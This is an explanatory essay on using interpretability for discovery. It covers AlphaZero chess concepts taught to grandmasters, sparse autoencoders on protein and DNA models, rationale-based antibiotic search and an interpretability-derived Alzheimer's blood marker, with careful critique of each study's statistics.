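Activations can also contain signs that a statement is likely to be false. Orgad and colleagues point to research that estimates a model's uncertainty from its internal representations, which could help users decide when to trust an answer. They also cite a 2025 paper by Obeso and colleagues on detecting invented names and other entities while the model is still writing. A chat service could underline them as they appear. Google runs probes on Gemini that use the same kind of information, but it uses them to spot concerns about users rather than to alert users to problems with Gemini's answers.

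A warning avoids some of the problems with explanations because it is quick to read and shows people where to look. Suppose a report contains 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, and a user has time to check 300. Checking at random would find about 15 of the false ones. If a detector flagged 80% of the false statements and 10% of the true ones, the user would have only 135 to check and would find 40 of the false ones.

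But the user might then assume that every unflagged statement was true. If the detector flagged only a fifth of the false statements, a user who checked only those would find 10, fewer than by checking at random. This risk is worth taking seriously because the clinicians missed more conditions when the AI gave no prediction. To find out whether warnings help, researchers would have to count the errors that users catch in both flagged and unflagged text.

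## Teaching grandmasters chess ideas found in AlphaZero

Chess programs have been stronger than the best humans for decades, so players may have a lot to learn from them. But players have to compete without a computer, unlike doctors, who can consult an AI system again for the next patient. An explanation of a program's move therefore helps a player only if it also applies to other positions.

AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search then follows the promising moves and replies several steps ahead. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for ideas missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four of the world's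 best players. Orgad and colleagues rate this work high on concreteness and validation.

### Human ideas inside the program

The earlier paper *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) used probes to follow AlphaZero's network through its training. Many human chess concepts became readable from the network's activations at about the time the program's openings were developing fastest. But the probes could find only concepts that people already had.

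Concepts without a human name may be more common in later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers.

Schut and colleagues chose two late layers of AlphaZero by comparing how the network's activations varied on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. The difference is only a rough sign that AlphaZero has extra ideas, since a direction need not correspond to anything a player would call an idea.

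### From a line of play to a direction

In this method a concept is a direction **v** in the network's activations, like the directions used for steering, but the researchers used it to recognise plans and not to change how the program plays. For any position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and inferior lines that it rejected. If the preferred line is better because it builds up something, such as more active pieces, the activations along it should score higher on that concept at every step. The method therefore looks for the simplest direction that separates the two lines:

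minimise |v<sub>1</sub>| + |v<sub>2</sub>| + … + |v<sub>n</sub>|

subject to **v**·**p**<sub>t</sub> ≥ **v**·**q**<sub>t</sub> at every step t

Here **p**<sub>t</sub> is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and **q**<sub>t</sub> is the activation after t moves of the inferior line. An all-zero direction would also satisfy the condition, so a useful solution needs a minimum gap between the two sides.

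Suppose the activations have only two numbers and the minimum gap is 1. The preferred line gives (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while the inferior line gives (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The simplest solution is **v** = (0.5, 0), which scores the preferred line 1.5 and 2 and the inferior line 0.5 and 1. The second number gets zero weight because it doesn't help to separate the lines. Layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, and minimising the sum sets most entries of **v** to zero.

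The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them could be arbitrary. They also compared the preferred line with inferior ones that branched off a few moves later, because any two lines differ in many ways.

The researchers focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% of the points against the weaker one. An idea that only the stronger version used was likely to be advanced.

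### Most candidates failed

A direction that separates a few lines of play may not apply to any other position. To find more examples of a concept, Schut and colleagues searched for positions where the same direction separated the preferred line from an inferior one. Each position became a puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

The researchers then checked whether an older version of AlphaZero could learn from the puzzles. This student chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of cases. They trained it on some of a concept's puzzles and tested it on others. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than one trained on the concept's puzzles. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

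To check whether an idea was new, the researchers built one set of basic directions from AlphaZero's games and another from human games. They kept a concept only if the AlphaZero set could reconstruct it more accurately, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first test, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. Passing the second test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, but not that it is new to grandmasters, who also know ideas that rarely appear in their games.

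### A bishop takes a detour

In one puzzle, White has to bring a bishop into play. The grandmaster moved it to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour drew forward one of the pawns that would have sheltered Black's king.

A few moves later, White gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six points together. White then continues to bring out the other pieces instead of attacking immediately. Because the pawn has moved, Black's king is vulnerable and White has the better position. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would be losing.

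Strong players already know how to provoke a weakness and that giving up a queen sometimes works, but the grandmaster was surprised to see the two combined. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn near White's king. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses while improving the position of one's own pieces, but say this may not capture all of it.

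### Four players, before and after

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in a study with three parts, each using four puzzles per concept. They first solved a set of puzzles without help, then went through the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

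| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". Even after seeing a solution, one described it as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

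All four scores rose, but nearly half of the 11 extra correct answers came from the first player. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant. This standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to 11 puzzles can't give one below about 0.32. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it can't be ruled out.

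The evidence for any single concept is much weaker. The player who studied the bishop's detour went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. A player with a steady 40% chance of solving each puzzle would, by chance, solve at least two more in the second set about one time in seven. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents deliberate bias but can still leave one set easier. Each player also studied different concepts, so no result has been repeated with a second person.

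### The concept or a general hint

The players can't have improved just by remembering moves, because the final puzzles were new to them. But they could have learned a much broader lesson, to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. They had also practiced this kind of puzzle before the second test.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the solutions may have primed the players in this way. They argue that grandmasters already look for unusual ideas and are harder to prime than weaker players. That is plausible, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the gain came from priming.

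The experiment would be more informative with a fairly small change, in which each player studies the solutions for two concepts and then takes a test on four. If scores rose as much on the two unstudied concepts, the players had probably learned a general habit. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct check, in which a person studies a superhuman chess concept and then predicts whether it applies to new positions. Someone who had only learned to look for surprising moves should do badly at this.

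The experiment with the student program did include a comparison, but its results are mixed evidence that the concepts are separate. Training on one concept's puzzles helped the student more than training on random positions, even when the student was tested on random positions. The puzzles may therefore have been better teaching material in general, not only examples of one idea.

A player who learns the concept may still not win more games. The study counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero, but AlphaZero can follow up a risky sacrifice far more accurately than a person. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that eng(ines' evaluations often have limited practical value for human players.

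### Learning from the moves alone

The grandmasters compared their own moves with AlphaZero's solutions, much as chess players have long done with engines. Interpretability determined which puzzles they studied, but they received no description of the concept and never saw an activation.

A coach could choose puzzles more simply, for example by picking positions where AlphaZero's two versions disagree, or where a strong player's first choice differs from the program's. The random positions in the student experiment are an easier baseline, because they need not be difficult or surprising. Until someone compares the concept puzzles with equally hard ones chosen in this simpler way, there is no evidence that interpretability taught the grandmasters more than ordinary engine study would have. Other researchers could attempt this comparison because the puzzles are public, although AlphaZero's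 code is not.

People can learn from a superhuman program without interpretability. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat a top professional at Go in 2016, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues showing that human players then improved. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the outcomes in different areas of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. After 2016, professionals kept more of these connected fights open at once, as neural engines do. But this increase began after 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, and the study had no comparison group of professionals who had avoided engines.

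*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison using a simpler game. Its 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network of links, each of which added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. Participants played in groups of eight, and each new group could watch and copy players from the one before. In half of the 30 chains of groups, three of the first eight players were programs that had learned the strategy.

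Among 600 people in the chains without programs, only one discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 chains with programs, people learned it in every later group, although the programs played only in the first group. About 30% to 50% of people in those later groups could describe the strategy in words. They had learned it from moves alone. But the strategy fits into one sentence, whereas the grandmasters found some of AlphaZero's ideas "very complicated".

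### Putting an engine's reasons into words

Some newer projects try to give players the verbal explanations that the grandmasters did not get. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes QUEEN, a language model that gives reasons for its moves. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) explains the choices of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, without looking at its activations. A language model writes short programs that test a position for a property, such as a trapped bishop. The method keeps the properties that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then explains the engine's move using those that best distinguish it from a weaker alternative.

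Like Schut and colleagues, Press and Golubev contrast good and inferior lines, but Press and Golubev's method produces concepts that are readable from the start. The researchers tested whether explanations from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 carried over to new positions. Explanations produced with the method scored 29.6%, compared with 3.1% when the researchers simply asked the model for explanations. Fifteen titled players preferred the method's explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference.

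A preference would not show that the players had learned anything. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers two basic chess tactics. Some workers saw only the best move, some also saw an empty explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous", and others read which pieces the move attacked. The researchers report that explanations, good or bad, tend to make people more satisfied.

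Their design includes the group missing from the grandmaster study, people who see only the best moves. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) turns the same comparison into a formula:

effect of explanations = average score after explained examples − average score after examples alone

Both groups take the test on new cases, without help. That study used a task other than chess. It tried explanations written by language models and concluded they were not yet good enough to teach people the strategy.

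## Finding biology inside DNA and protein models

Biologists can test a model's ideas in a laboratory, whereas chess players mostly have to rely on engines to judge whether one of AlphaZero's ideas is sound. Biologists also have many models to take ideas from. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, usually written A, C, G and T, and a protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. Researchers can write either as a string of letters and train a model to predict missing letters, much as they train language models on text. Nobody tells the model where the genes are or what the proteins do, but it predicts better if it learns patterns that depend on these things.

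A scientist who only needs predictions can use a DNA or protein model without looking inside it. Looking inside may reveal known biology, which is some reassurance about the model but not a discovery. Anything unfamiliar is only a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. Hinton and Elman hoped that their networks would resemble the mind, whereas a biologist only needs the network to have learned something true about nature.

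### Protein features and missing labels

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model. Each of its six layers has 320 neurons, and the autoencoder for each layer has 10,240 features. The researchers compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have labelled parts of proteins, such as the places where a protein binds to another molecule. They tested 433 kinds of label and scored each match between a feature and a label with a standard measure:

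F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision measures what share of the amino acids that activate a feature have the label. Recall normally measures what share of the labelled amino acids activate the feature, but this penalises very specific features. One feature activated on just two amino acids in each region of a certain kind, though such regions are hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011, so its F1 was about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead defined recall as the share of labelled regions in which the feature activated at all, which raised this feature's F1 to 1. A high score therefore shows that a feature detects a kind of region, but not that it marks where the region begins and ends.

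Up to 2,548 features in a layer scored above 0.5 for some label, compared with at most 46 neurons. These counts exaggerate the difference, because the autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. About a quarter of the features and a seventh of the neurons passed the threshold. The variety of labels is better evidence, since the features matched 143 kinds and the neurons only 15. Simon and Zou also trained new autoencoders of the same size on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. These had features for individual amino acids but none for the biological concepts in Swiss-Prot, so the original features must depend on what ESM-2 had learned.

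The findings so far are rediscoveries, because experts had already written the labels. But some features also became active on proteins that lacked the expected label. One feature responds to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, had already recorded the pattern in that protein. A different feature marked possible sites where some bacterial enzymes bind magnesium and a sugar compound. Swiss-Prot had no binding sites for these enzymes, and Simon and Zou say the predicted sites still need validation.

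Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) call this approach "studying the model to study the biology" in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*. They found that ESM-2 has both features that apply to many proteins and features specific to one family. Some features that were useful for prediction matched no known function, and the researchers proposed that these might reflect unknown mechanisms.

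A feature can match a label without the model using that feature. *From conservation scores to language models*, a 2026 review, makes the same point about attention. In some protein models, up to 63% of the strongest attention links join amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance, but this doesn't prove that the models rely on the protein's shape to make predictions.

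Simon and Zou have better evidence for a simple case. In collagen, the protein that strengthens skin and bone, every third amino acid is glycine. They raised the activity of features that respond to this repeating pattern at a single glycine. The model then gave glycine a higher probability three places later, where they had changed nothing. Features that respond to glycine in general had no such effect at a distance.

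Newer studies have compared features with laboratory measurements. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) examined mutations that replace one amino acid with another. Such a mutation can turn off a feature that matches a known function, such as binding to a particular molecule. Proteins in which this happened at more positions had lost more function in laboratory tests. The method had not used those test results, so the agreement is evidence that the features track function. However, the experiments were not designed to test predictions based on the features.

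*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) looked for what lets nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Some of the model's features picked out known stabilising parts, and others picked out amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. A laboratory could test these amino acids by replacing them and heating the nanobody. Experts had to interpret each feature by hand, which took a lot of work.

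Simon and Zou described models that predict a protein's three-dimensional structure as a crucial next step for sparse autoencoders. *PairSAE* (2026) has since extended the method to models that predict how several molecules fold together.

### Genes and viruses in Evo 2

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe the DNA model Evo 2 in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). They trained it on 9 trillion DNA letters from all the main branches of life, and it can read a million letters at once. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on one of the model's layers. To find a feature for genes, for example, they looked for one that was more active inside known genes than outside them.

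In this way they found features for genes, for places where regulatory proteins attach to DNA, and for structural elements of the proteins that genes encode. Other features marked the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep when they make a protein, and introns, the parts they cut out. Each search began with something biologists had already labelled, so these are rediscoveries by design.

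Evo 2 features identified using human DNA also marked the exons of a woolly mammoth gene. Evo 2 had never trained on mammoth DNA, but it had trained on the African elephant's genome, and the mammoth's exon positions came from a comparison with the elephant. The test is therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar species than it seems.

One feature in Evo 2 responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also becomes active in CRISPR arrays, where bacteria keep short pieces of viral DNA between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. The feature stayed active when researchers scrambled the viral pieces, but its pattern of activity broke down when they replaced the repeats. They concluded that Evo 2 had learned to associate this arrangement with viruses and had not just memorised viral DNA. This is a drawback for someone using the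 feature to look for viruses, because it can be active where there is no viral DNA.

*LAMBDA*, a 2026 benchmark, tested the feature as a prophage detector. The feature scored 0.636 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is a perfect detector and 0 is no better than chance. An ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2 scored 0.680. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others its activity was noisy or unrelated to them. Brixi and colleagues had found the feature with the help of labels from geNomad, an existing prophage detector, so biologists could already find prophages without the feature.

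Other DNA models may be harder to interpret. *Hidden State Genomics*, from May 2026, trained sparse autoencoders on all 24 layers of the Nucleotide Transformer model. Matches between the autoencoders' features and known regulatory elements varied by layer and were not enough to show what caused the model's predictions.

Simple probes on Evo 2 have given stronger results on a medical problem. When a patient's DNA differs from the usual sequence, doctors often cannot tell whether the difference, called a variant, causes disease. ClinVar, a public database, lists 4.2 million variants, and the effect of about half is uncertain. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*, joint work with the Mayo Clinic from 2026, reports a probe that distinguished harmful from harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 of them, where 0.5 is chance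 and 1 is perfect.

Further probes estimate which known elements a variant disrupts, such as the boundary of an exon, and a language model turns their output into a written explanation. On 154 well-established variants, a language model rated these explanations 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probes, from basic information about the variant. The comparison with a simpler method is fair, but it doesn't show that geneticists would make better diagnoses with these explanations. As Goodfire acknowledges, the probes can detect only mechanisms that biologists already know, and experiments still have to confirm the explanations.

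Without a trained probe, Evo 2 can perform worse than more specialised tools. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) compared several methods on 39 variants of a single gene. Evo 2 scored 0.708, while two models built for that gene scored 0.903 and 0.925, and AlphaMissense, a general tool for variants that alter proteins, scored 0.935. A large model may therefore not be the best predictor for a particular question, or the best one to explain, though the sample was small and included only 11 probably harmless variants.

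### A new class of antibiotics

Wong and colleagues went further in an antibiotic search published in *Nature* in 2023, in which explanations of the models' predictions led to compounds that worked in living animals. They first measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and whether they harmed human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The networks then predicted the effects of 12,076,365 other compounds.

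The researchers kept the compounds that the networks rated as likely to kill bacteria and unlikely to harm human cells. An algorithm then cut away atoms and bonds from each one in search of a small part that would still get a high score by itself. Wong and colleagues call this part a rationale. It is a kind of feature attribution that highlights part of a molecule instead of part of a picture. Compounds with the same rationale form a possible structural class. Chemists already group drugs this way (penicillin and its relatives, for example, share a ring of four atoms), so they could use the explanation without learning about neural networks.

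The team tested 283 of the roughly 12 million compounds that the networks had scored. Compounds that acted against *S. aureus* were more common in the classes based on rationales. One class worked against MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, two kinds of bacteria that resist important antibiotics, and the bacteria did not easily develop resistance to it. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh.

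This confirms in the laboratory that the class works. It doesn't prove that the rationale is the part of the molecule that kills bacteria. To check that, chemists would have to alter that part and see whether the effect disappears. A compound that works in mice may also never become a medicine. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, write that about 90% of candidate drugs have traditionally failed before human trials or in the first phase of them, because they were toxic or didn't work.

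### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente announced that they had found a new kind of marker for Alzheimer's disease by examining an AI model. Goodfire sells this kind of analysis and presents the project as a customer story, so both companies have an interest in its success.

The marker concerns short pieces of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente had trained a model, Pleiades, on human DNA, including these pieces and their methyl groups, chemical marks that help control genes. The trade magazine GEN reported that Pleiades could reconstruct such pieces with 83% of the letters correct. To detect Alzheimer's, the company trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations for blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. The two groups were similar in age and sex.

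Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes could read the length of each DNA piece, and how methylated it was, from the activations. But a probe can't show which of these the classifier used. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and the activity of all nine correlated strongly with length. This surprised the team, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to differences in methylation but not to the length of these pieces.

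The team then built a much simpler classifier that did not use Pleiades. For each of 354 regions of the genome, it calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short pieces, giving 2,478 measures in total. The team drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept only the 11 measures selected in at least 90 of them. This precaution is weaker than it looks, because with so many measures to choose from, over 100 would seem related to the disease at the usual 5% threshold even if none were, and resampling the same people tends to reproduce chance patterns in their data.

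The important test is therefore the one on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. Goodfire also tested two older kinds of marker the same way for comparison.

| Measures used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the DNA pieces | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
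| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Length did better than chance, but the evidence that it is the best marker is weak. If the estimates for length and methylation were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Both estimates come from the same 25 people, so the true figure could be different, but 25 people are too few to rank the markers with any confidence.

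Goodfire also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, no better than chance. The company takes this as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's. But the classifier would also fail on Parkinson's if it had learned some peculiarity of the Alzheimer's samples unrelated to the disease.

The length of DNA pieces in a blood sample can depend on how people collect and store it, so such a peculiarity is a serious possibility. The team tried to reduce this problem by ranking the regions within each person instead of comparing raw lengths between people. Goodfire still warns that length may be related to something other than the disease, and that only experiments can establish a biological cause. It says validation in larger groups is under way. Until those results are available, the marker is a hypothesis with some early support.

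Interpretability made a real but limited contribution by suggesting length as something to try. Cancer researchers had used the lengths of such DNA pieces to detect tumours since at least 2019, so someone could have got the idea from their work. Anyone who included length among the candidate markers could then have produced the whole table without Pleiades or an autoencoder. But according to Goodfire, nobody had studied length systematically for Alzheimer's, and a good reason to try one candidate out of many can save a lot of time.

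### Whether a discovery needs an explanation

Scientists tested the antibiotic halicin in the laboratory without any explanation of this kind. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* recounts how Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of 2,335 compounds and used it to search for new ones that kill bacteria. It picked out halicin, which is chemically unlike known antibiotics and kills bacteria in a new way. The experiment showed that halicin worked, regardless of how the network had selected it, and scientists could learn how it works by studying the compound itself. On this view, explaining the model is optional, because a good experiment will show whether its prediction is right.

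This argument is strong when experiments are cheap, because a laboratory that can test thousands of compounds in a week gains little from thinking harder about which to test. But proving that a compound is safe and works in animals takes far longer, and most candidates fail. If the first compound turns out to be toxic, a score alone doesn't show chemists what to change. A rationale at least suggests which part of the molecule to keep while they alter the rest.

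An explanation helps narrow a search only if it improves on the model's own ranking. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 out of 1,000 promising compounds, and 100 of the 1,000 would work. Choosing at random would find about five. Choosing by the explanation might find ten, but testing the 50 highest-scoring compounds might also find ten. In that case the explanation would have saved no experiments, although it might still tell chemists what the successful compounds had in common.

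Explanations can also lead researchers to search in the wrong place. They tend to follow up the features they can name, which are usually the ones closest to what they already know. If a genetic variant acts through an unknown mechanism, for example, Goodfire's probes would describe it in terms of known mechanisms. Halicin was valuable partly because it did not resemble familiar antibiotics, and a search that rejected anything without a familiar explanation might have missed it.

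The case for explanations is stronger when a model may be using a shortcut, an accidental pattern in its data that predicts the answer. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk did well on hospital records, but the pattern it relied on would have made it dangerous in use. A similar mistake is possible in the Alzheimer's work. If staff had processed the patients' blood later than the healthy people's, a classifier could have learned to detect the delay. It would still score well in any study with the same delay, so repeating the test might not reveal the fault.

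Researchers who know that the classifier relies on length can design a better experiment, in which they split blood from the same people into several tubes, leave each tube standing for a different time, and check whether the diagnosis changes. A larger study with strict sample-handling rules might expose the same fault without that knowledge, but it would cost much more, and a poor result would not show what had gone wrong.

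So the answer depends on how much an experiment costs, whether it would catch the likely mistakes, and what the scientist wants. Doctors often prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, but a biologist who wants to know why cells release shorter pieces of DNA in Alzheimer's disease learns very little from an accurate score.

A direct test would give two teams the same model and the same number of experiments. One team would use only the model's scores to choose what to test, the other would also have explanations, and the test would compare how many discoveries each team confirmed. Wong and colleagues came closest to this when they tested 283 compounds, which let them compare compounds that belonged to a rationale's class with compounds that did not.
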